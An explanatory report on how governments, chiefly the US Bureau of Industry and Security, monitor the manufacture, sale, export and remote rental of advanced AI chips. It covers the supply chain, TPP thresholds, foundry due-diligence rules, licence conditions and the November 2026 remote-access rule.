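# Monitoring the supply of advanced chips and computing resources to AI developers

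## What is being monitored, and why do governments start with chips?

AI chip monitoring is governments' effort to learn who makes the processors behind large AI systems, who buys them, where they run and who uses them. An AI chip here means a processor that is powerful enough to train or run AI at large scale and is subject to export controls. The usual example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. Training, in which a model learns from data, can use tens of thousands of these chips at once. Inference, which is running a finished model for its users, uses more of the world's AI chips than training does. People in the field call the computing power these chips provide "compute".

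The United States has written most of the rules so far, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS wrote its chip rules mainly to keep advanced processors away from China, and much of today's monitoring developed for that purpose. A system designed to stop exports won't necessarily help with the other questions people now bring to it.

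### One chip, from designer to developer

Nvidia designs the H100 chip but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that manufactures chips for other firms. Nvidia's records include the chip's specifications and the number of units it ordered. TSMC's records include the number of silicon wafers it processed for each customer. Because each wafer yields a limited number of chips, the wafer count sets an upper limit on how many H100s can exist.

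Few other firms could hold a record like TSMC's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest, though the exact shares are now out of date. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. BIS has since given foundries a role in enforcement. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for foundries and for the firms that package the chips.

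In packaging, the foundry or an outside assembly and test company cuts the wafer into individual chips, mounts each beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that keeps the processor supplied with data) and tests the result. The packager is the first firm that can count working H100s. Every package needs this memory, which usually comes from other manufacturers, so their delivery records could in principle provide a separate check on the packager's count. In December 2024, BIS extended export controls to certain high-bandwidth memory.

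A server maker then builds the chips into machines, commonly eight to a server, and most customers buy these servers rather than individual chips. The server maker's record of which chip went into which machine therefore links the factory's count of chips to the count on the market. A foreign-made AI chip that falls under the US export rules stays under them when built into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

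The server may go straight to its user or pass through one or more distributors. A distributor holds invoices, shipping papers and customs entries, and knows who paid, but it may not know where its customer resells the machine. Diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow, is most likely at this stage, because each resale adds a company whose records the manufacturer never sees. The monthly reports that BIS introduced for some sales in November 2026 show how much a seller can record if it has to, covering the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its power, the quantity and the date.

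Finally, an operator installs the server in a data centre. The operator knows which machines it has, how much electricity they draw and which customers use them. The AI developer is often one of those customers and owns no chips. In 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a few companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon were large enough to own their compute, while most developers relied on cloud companies. When a developer rents chips, only the operator's customer accounts link each chip to the person using it. For years those accounts mattered little to export control because, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS changed that position only with its November 2026 rule on remote access, the use of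 chips over a network without possessing them.

No single company in the supply chain has a chip's full history. Nvidia knows how many H100s it ordered, and a cloud company knows who rented a given machine on a given day, but an official who wants to connect those facts needs records from every company in between. Near the factory, a few large companies hold the records, but further down the chain there are many companies across many jurisdictions, and some have reasons to keep poor records.

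### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

A regulator could instead try to monitor the data, algorithms or researchers behind AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* again gives the most detailed argument for choosing chips. It begins with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model therefore needs an enormous amount of hardware, which a government can track and control.

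The paper gives four reasons for starting with chips: detectability, quantifiability, excludability and supply chain concentration. Large groups of chips are conspicuous. One of Nvidia's own servers with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Officials can also count chips and look up their performance in specification sheets. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Because so few firms make the chips and the machines used to produce them, a rule that binds a handful of companies covers nearly the whole supply.

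Algorithms and data are harder to regulate than chips. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner loses nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. The paper rates compute high on all four properties, and rates data, algorithms and human talent high on none. It rates trained models high on one, because few firms can produce them, but a model is a file, and a thief can run a copy on far fewer chips than its training required.

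Detectability is probably the weakest of the four. Most large data centres show up in satellite images, but an owner can hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and observers can't tell whose model is running even in a data centre they can see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments should both track chips from the factory and search for secret buildings, but rely more on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly about distributed training, in which many smaller sites work together as one. As that technique improves, a large training run will still need chips but will no longer need a single huge building that uses a lot of power.

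Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would be only a proxy for what it can build, and the relationship between the two keeps changing as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

The supply chain is concentrated today, but the controls themselves may erode that concentration. If China cannot buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own, and Nvidia and TSMC would have no record of chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. Critics of the controls pointed to the advanced chip that Huawei put in its phones in 2023. Defenders answered that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. Both can be right, since the controls could have sped up an effort that was already under way.

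### How BIS measures a chip

Counting is only useful if the units are comparable, and an H100 is worth many older chips. BIS therefore uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice as many, but its TPP is still about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful when someone quotes its speed at half the precision.

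WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. The remote-access rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. That is close to TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H200 is a later Nvidia chip with more and faster memory, which makes it better for many AI tasks, but it has the same TPP as the H100 because the formula leaves out memory.

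### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an American cloud company buys 120,000 H100s, installs them in Texas as one cluster and rents them all to one American developer. How a government should assess this arrangement depends on why it is monitoring chips.

An official who enforces export controls has almost no interest in the purchase, because the chips have not left the country. The official checks whether a particular chip has reached a place, user or use that the law forbids. BIS (2023) says the controls are meant to limit China's access to technology for military modernisation, including AI models that could help to design weapons, so a large American developer is not their target.

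The same purchase would matter greatly to an official who wants to know which developers have large computing resources. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 sought this information by requiring companies to report the existence, location and total power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which at 16-bit precision is about 100,000 H100s. The gap between that threshold and the remote-access rule's 760 H100s shows how much the two aims differ. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export records cannot replace the reports it required, because they cover only foreign sales, and a sale to a cloud company does not reveal who rents the machines.

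If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, China would want to check the cluster in Texas rather than take the US government's word for it. Verifying an international agreement is the hardest of the three tasks, because the party hiding something may be a state, with a state's resources, and because one government cannot subpoena another. Scher and Thiergart write with this kind of adversary in mind. They also note that export controls, by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, reduce the number of governments that would have to take part in an agreement. But denying a country chips can also make it less willing to open its data centres to inspectors, and it is not clear which effect would be larger.

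A declaration is a statement that a firm or state must give an authority about what it makes, holds, sells or uses. If the cloud company reports 120,000 chips in Texas, that is a declaration, and it may be true. Verification means checking the number against evidence that the company does not fully control, such as the server maker's delivery records or an inspector's own count. A second document from the same company adds little, since whoever falsified the first could falsify the second. The supplier reports of November 2026 are declarations.

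Scher and Thiergart divide chip verification into two steps. The first is to establish where the chips are at some starting date, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories. The second is to make sure the chips stay under observation. A mistake in the first step is hard to repair later, because if nobody counted a chip at the factory, nobody will notice that it is missing from a data centre.

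### US controls since 2022

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration to try to manage the spread of AI chips globally, not only to China. The rule required licences worldwide and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes its three tiers. Buyers in 19 low-risk destinations faced few restrictions, buyers in 25 embargoed destinations, including China, could effectively buy nothing, and BIS would approve exports to everyone else up to a limit. Nvidia and AMD objected that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers.

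In May 2025 the new administration announced that it was dropping the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* was typical of the headlines, but it was premature by eighteen months, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect but not enforced. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records two versions of the press release, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". The earlier chip controls stayed in force throughout.

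- 7 October 2022: BIS released controls on advanced computing chips, and on the equipment for making them, directed at China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS revised the chip controls and extended the licence requirement to many more countries, with effect from 17 November.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which had formally taken effect two days earlier, with 15 May as the main date for compliance.
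- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved certain chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS published the remote-access rule, which took effect the same day and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over certain foreign-made chips, and will take public comments until 19 January 2027.

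## What must chip makers and sellers report?

As of early December 2026, US law did not require companies to report every AI chip they made or sold. BIS collects information mainly where it expects diversion. Foundries report on chip designers that BIS has not yet vetted, sellers justify an export when they apply for a licence, and since November sellers also file monthly reports on certain purchases by American companies. A chip that Nvidia designs, TSMC makes and an American company buys for a data centre in Germany may not appear in any of these records.

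### The Huawei case and the foundry rule

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Huawei had been on the US Entity List since 2019, which meant companies needed a licence to supply it with controlled goods. Since 2020 US rules had also barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo to the Entity List.

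Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim of RAND, another research organisation, estimated almost three million. TSMC's records could settle the number, but they listed the wrong customer. A laboratory discovered the scheme when it bought the finished product and opened it. No report to BIS had revealed it.

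When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) published its foundry due-diligence rule on 16 January 2025, it described several ways a chip designer can mislead a foundry. Until then, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. A dishonest customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a separate packaging company to build it into something more powerful. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the control limits anyway. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know how fast the chip was, because its contract could forbid it from analysing the customer's design file.

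The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if a foundry makes it with an advanced process, roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or anything newer. As BIS first wrote the rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized". The foundry can then accept the designer's own classification of the chip.
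- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as its tests because manufacturers can check both themselves, whereas they would have to rely on the designer's claims about a chip's performance. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it could never pass the transistor count test.

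BIS started with 24 approved packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It looked at each company's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China cannot join either list, because BIS believes such a company could be pressured to mislead the foundry.

Chip designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries hold provisional "authorized" status if they agree to supply information about themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally gave them until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that date, a designer that has applied keeps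 its provisional status for 180 days.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the AI chips they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, the products, the model numbers if the foundry knows them, and the quantity sold. The foundry must also attach a completed vetting form, which covers the designer's legitimacy, any match with US government screening lists, and warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If a suspicious answer remains unexplained, the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

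These reports do not cover approved designers, so TSMC does not have to list the H100s it makes for Nvidia. That makes sense if the aim is to catch another customer like Sophgo, since BIS would learn nothing about unfamiliar customers from Nvidia's orders. But the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips, so BIS cannot use them to count the global total or even the number TSMC produced in a quarter.

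The November 2026 rule made the test much stricter for designers from higher-risk countries. The stricter test covers designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, the countries for which BIS already required chip licences, plus five new ones. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries. According to the National Law Review, BIS removed two of the ways these designers could overcome the presumption, so the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorized. A Chinese-owned designer can be neither, which appears to mean that its advanced chips now need a licence even when they are too small to be of much use for AI.

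BIS also added a licence requirement, for all destinations, on controlled AI chips that a foundry makes for a designer who is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israel, a US ally with a large chip-design industry, is outside the groups of countries whose companies can be authorized. Israeli AI chip designers that BIS had not already approved therefore faced disruption from the first day.

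Under these rules, TSMC could not have accepted Sophgo's order based on a transistor count. But the rules still depend on knowing who the designer really is. A company with hidden Chinese owners and a plausible office in Taiwan could present itself as eligible for authorized status, and the main obstacle would be a questionnaire that the foundry checks. BIS reported persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

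### Licences and the conditions on H200 sales

Once the chip is a finished product, BIS learns about it mainly through licence applications. A seller needs a licence to send AI chips to any of the roughly 45 countries, with some exceptions, and to supply a restricted-country company anywhere in the world. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to most of these companies, meaning it will refuse the licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

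The January 2026 policy on sales to China gives the best idea of how much BIS can demand in return for more favorable treatment. BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919 according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

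The seller then has to meet a list of conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- The total performance of the product shipped to China and Macau must be no more than half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China up to 400,000.
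- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or to weapons programmes, and such users must not get remote access to them.
- The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the enquiries a supplier makes into who its customers are and what they will do with the product.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
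- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Only the laboratory test is verification in the strict sense. The laboratory must be based in the United States and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It can test a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel through the United States on their way to China. The test is a good way to catch a chip that is more powerful than the seller claimed, but it can't show where the chip goes afterwards. For that, the seller relies largely on what its Chinese customer tells it. BIS has promised to confirm the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

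The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities elsewhere, so under the January text a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Jakarta. One possible justification is that a sale through the new route requires a laboratory test and a good deal of paperwork, while chips sold through third countries had been harder to track.

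BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 extra licence applications a year. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the chips to be imported.

### The five-country licence and the monthly report

After the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes this mostly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers remotely, and to some smuggling. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by requiring a licence for AI chips sent to or moved within these four countries and Brazil. In *Addressing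 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS describes all five as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. Besides US national security, it considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. This gives those governments a reason to collect better information of their own.

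A seller does not need the five-country licence if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the destination, date, quantity, TPP, product, export control classification and stock code.

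If a server maker delivers 4,000 H200s to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company on 10 December 2026, its report is due on Monday 4 January 2027, since 1 January is a holiday. From the report, BIS will learn that about 63 million TPP of new computing power (4,000 × 15,832) has gone to Malaysia, and which American parent is responsible for it. That amount is more than five times the threshold in the remote-access rule. BIS previously had no routine report that combined these facts.

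The report describes one transaction on one date. It contains no serial numbers, so an inspector who later finds an H200 in a warehouse could not use it to tell whether the chip came from this shipment. The report also doesn't change if the chips move. If the cloud company sells 500 of them to a Malaysian firm the following spring, that sale needs its own licence, but the December report will still list the original company as holding all 4,000 chips. BIS learns of the resale only if the reseller applies for the licence, which a smuggler won't do.

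Many legitimate sales also fall outside the monthly reports. The same American cloud company could buy 4,000 H200s for Japan without triggering a report, and purchases inside the United States are not exports. BIS made separate arrangements for the United Arab Emirates, where most shipments need a licence that BIS presumes it will approve. Shipments there need no destination licence if the recipient and all the end users are on a list that BIS has cleared in advance. Because the monthly reports cover only American companies' purchases in five countries, they are a poor basis for estimating the world's total.

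### What other governments collect

On 1 December 2026, after the rule took effect in November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that his government did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers so that officials could record them and watch for onward shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. American suppliers must now include some of those names in their monthly reports to BIS.

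Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) mistakenly dates this requirement to July 2026. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), a version of the same report, gives the correct year, and *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) also places the controls in 2025.

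A permit system creates a record only when an exporter applies, so it misses chips that arrive and stay in the country and chips that are shipped out without a permit. Malaysian officials investigating alleged re-exports have therefore turned to customs declarations and shipping manifests. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari said he had not yet seen any document proving that data centre tenants had traded the chips. The lack of documents is weak evidence either way, because shippers fill in the manifests themselves and smugglers are unlikely to declare AI servers accurately.

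Johari wants a law that would make data centres disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, chips such as the H100) they import and how much electricity they use. He told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that the disclosure would cover only GPUs under US export controls. Such a law would help Malaysia to enforce the American rules, but it would not measure the country's total AI computing power, because data centres would not have to declare Chinese chips. The government expects to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

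A report needs to separate the buyer from the destination. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia booked 18% of its revenue from customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2%, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore. Counting chips by invoice would have placed most of those billed to Singapore in the wrong country. The Singaporean government licenses strategic exports under its own law and has said that it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it does prosecute deception. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up.

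Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made, requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need permission to supply. Taiwan can therefore block a sale like the one to Huawei under its own law, independently of BIS.

The European Union collects chip data mainly because it fears shortages. Under the European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, the European Commission maps the semiconductor supply chain to identify likely bottlenecks and the products and factories European industry depends on. The mapping could show, for example, that European carmakers rely on a single foreign factory. If the EU declares a supply crisis, the Commission can require companies to provide information about their production capacity and disruptions. The mapping does not trace individual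 AI chips to their owners and was not designed to do so.

China inspects imports of advanced chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs officers had stepped up inspections at major ports to look for Nvidia processors, while Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying them. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and its regulators had questioned the security of Nvidia's products. The inspections could give Chinese officials a better picture of smuggled American chips than BIS has, but those officials have little reason to share it.

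### Notice to Congress

Companies report to the executive branch, and the AI Overwatch Act would require the executive branch to report to Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, shortly after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

The bill's procedure is based on the one for arms sales. Before the Commerce Department could license the export of advanced AI chips to China or another adversary, it would have to notify committees in both houses, which would have 30 days to review the sale. Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution.

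Blocking a licence would be difficult in practice. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale in this way. The notice itself may matter more, because companies' licence applications are normally confidential and members of Congress often learn about chip sales from the press or from the companies. A formal notice would give them the facts while there was still time to object. Opponents argue that a Chinese buyer who has to wait for a debate in Congress may order from Huawei instead.

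### What the rules cost, and whom

BIS's estimates probably understate how long this paperwork takes. It expected the 100 additional applications under the H200 policy to add 28.3 hours of work a year in total, or about 17 minutes each. A seller who has to document its American supply, collect security procedures from a Chinese customer and arrange laboratory tests will surely spend longer than that. When BIS extended the deadline for chip designers, it expected 20 more approved designers to spend 385 hours in total, or about 19 hours each.

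BIS tried to limit the burden on foundry customers. Few foundries can make AI chips, so it made the foundries file the quarterly reports, and the much larger number of designers and packaging companies do not have to file separately. The exemption for American buyers in the five countries also eases the burden, by replacing a licence that could take months with a form. It may cover a large share of the trade, since Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November that the very large cloud operators in his country were mostly Western.

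Companies also complain that they learn what a rule means only after they have to obey it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip firms, raised questions about specific provisions of the foundry rule in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), which reached BIS in March, six weeks after companies had to start complying. The November 2026 rule also took effect before the public could comment, and Legal 500 lists basic matters that BIS left open, including the factors it will weigh in its case-by-case reviews of data centres. Defenders of this practice usually argue that a long warning would invite buyers to stockpile chips before the deadline, which is a good reason to act quickly but a weaker reason to leave the criteria vague.

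Export controls cost chip makers far more in lost sales than in paperwork. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It argues that such losses leave less money for research and hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

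Supporters of the controls reply that AI chips have been scarce, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China will usually find another buyer. The H200 conditions rest on the same assumption, since BIS would not need to protect American customers' orders if chips were plentiful. The argument works less well for the H20, which Nvidia had built for one market and could not easily sell elsewhere. It also doesn't address Nvidia's worry about Huawei. Supporters generally accept that risk in order to limit China's computing power in the meantime.

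The November rule could also hurt countries that host data centres. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule would cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction.

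Most of these losses come from licence requirements, which can stop a sale. The main drawbacks of monthly reporting, which doesn't block sales, are the staff time it takes and the risk of exposing a customer's plans. A government that only wanted to know where AI chips were could require far more reporting than BIS does now, with far fewer lost sales.

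## What must data centres find out about their customers?

BIS can learn from a monthly report on 4,000 H200s sent to Malaysia which American cloud company received them, but not who will be using them the following spring. The company could rent 1,000 of the chips to a Malaysian bank in January and the same 1,000 to an AI developer from Shanghai in March. No chip would move, and no seller would have a new sale to report. A chip may change owners once or twice in its life, but its users can change every hour, and only the company that runs the machines has a record of those users.

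For years BIS did not require that record. In January 2009 it advised that rented computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the 2009 opinion, a provider did not even have to ask a customer's nationality, according to the Japanese company Timewell. Chinese companies that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Singapore. In October 2023 BIS prohibited the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review explains that BIS did not specify whether a chip that a Chinese company only rented was "for" that company.

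### Earlier plans for customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's October 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed a method from banking. It called on the US government to make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Officials would set the computing threshold with the industry and revise it as the technology changed, so that developers of ordinary models would not be affected. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time but has no such control over chips the customer already owns.

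The US government tried to introduce parts of the scheme but never enacted the whole of it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the legal basis for the training reports, but he kept the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021.

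The 2023 order's requirement to report large clusters ended in much the same way. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, so regular reporting never began. The requirement covered only clusters within a single data centre that had very fast connections between machines. The order required reports from cluster owners and, separately, from developers training the largest models. Together, these reports might have shown which developers were using which American data centres. No US rule does this today.

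BIS also tried an incentive. In autumn 2024 it began to let foreign data centres apply for advance approval. American exporters could then ship to approved centres under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS could ask applicants for details of their customers. The November 2026 rule abolished this programme.

The last step before that rule was a BIS policy statement of May 2025, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also said that a foreign company training such models could be added to the Entity List. There was still no fixed amount of computing power above which a supplier needed a licence.

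### The remote-access rule since 19 November 2026

BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but its rules now also depend on how the chips will be used. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

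The National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s, which takes 95 servers of eight chips each. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. 223 of Nvidia's B300s reach the threshold, so four of the company's largest racks, which hold 72 each, are enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

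TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not appear to depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year would not, even though the second company gets far more computing done.

BIS adds together the computing power of data centres whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites in ways that could meet this description, so they may have to count a customer's chips across several countries.

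**Ultimate parents.** The rule covers a company's foreign subsidiaries as well as its head office. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22. An operator with a customer from one of the less obvious countries should therefore check the official list.

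The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. But BIS also expects data centres to check whether people in those countries directly or indirectly own or control the customer. It wants to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a business to escape the rule. Suppose a Singaporean start-up has a Singaporean parent, but Chinese investors own 30% of it and appoint two of its directors. The data centre has to find this out, and somebody then has to decide whether it amounts to control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

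**Customers who work for others.** A customer with no restricted-country owner can still count towards the threshold. In the rule's preamble, BIS includes customers that train models for a restricted-country company, take part in training them, or provide models to one. The last category could be very large. If a Korean developer rents 5,000 H100s in Japan and sells access to its model to thousands of businesses, including a retailer in Shenzhen, it's hard to see how the data centre would work out how much of that computing power was "for" the retailer.

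A chip supplier must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or obtain a licence.

The supplier keeps this information and gives it to BIS on request, so BIS does not automatically receive a list of the world's cloud customers. HeadTopics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips* reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must identify their end users. That is roughly right, but much of what they disclose may stay in the files of Nvidia or a server maker.

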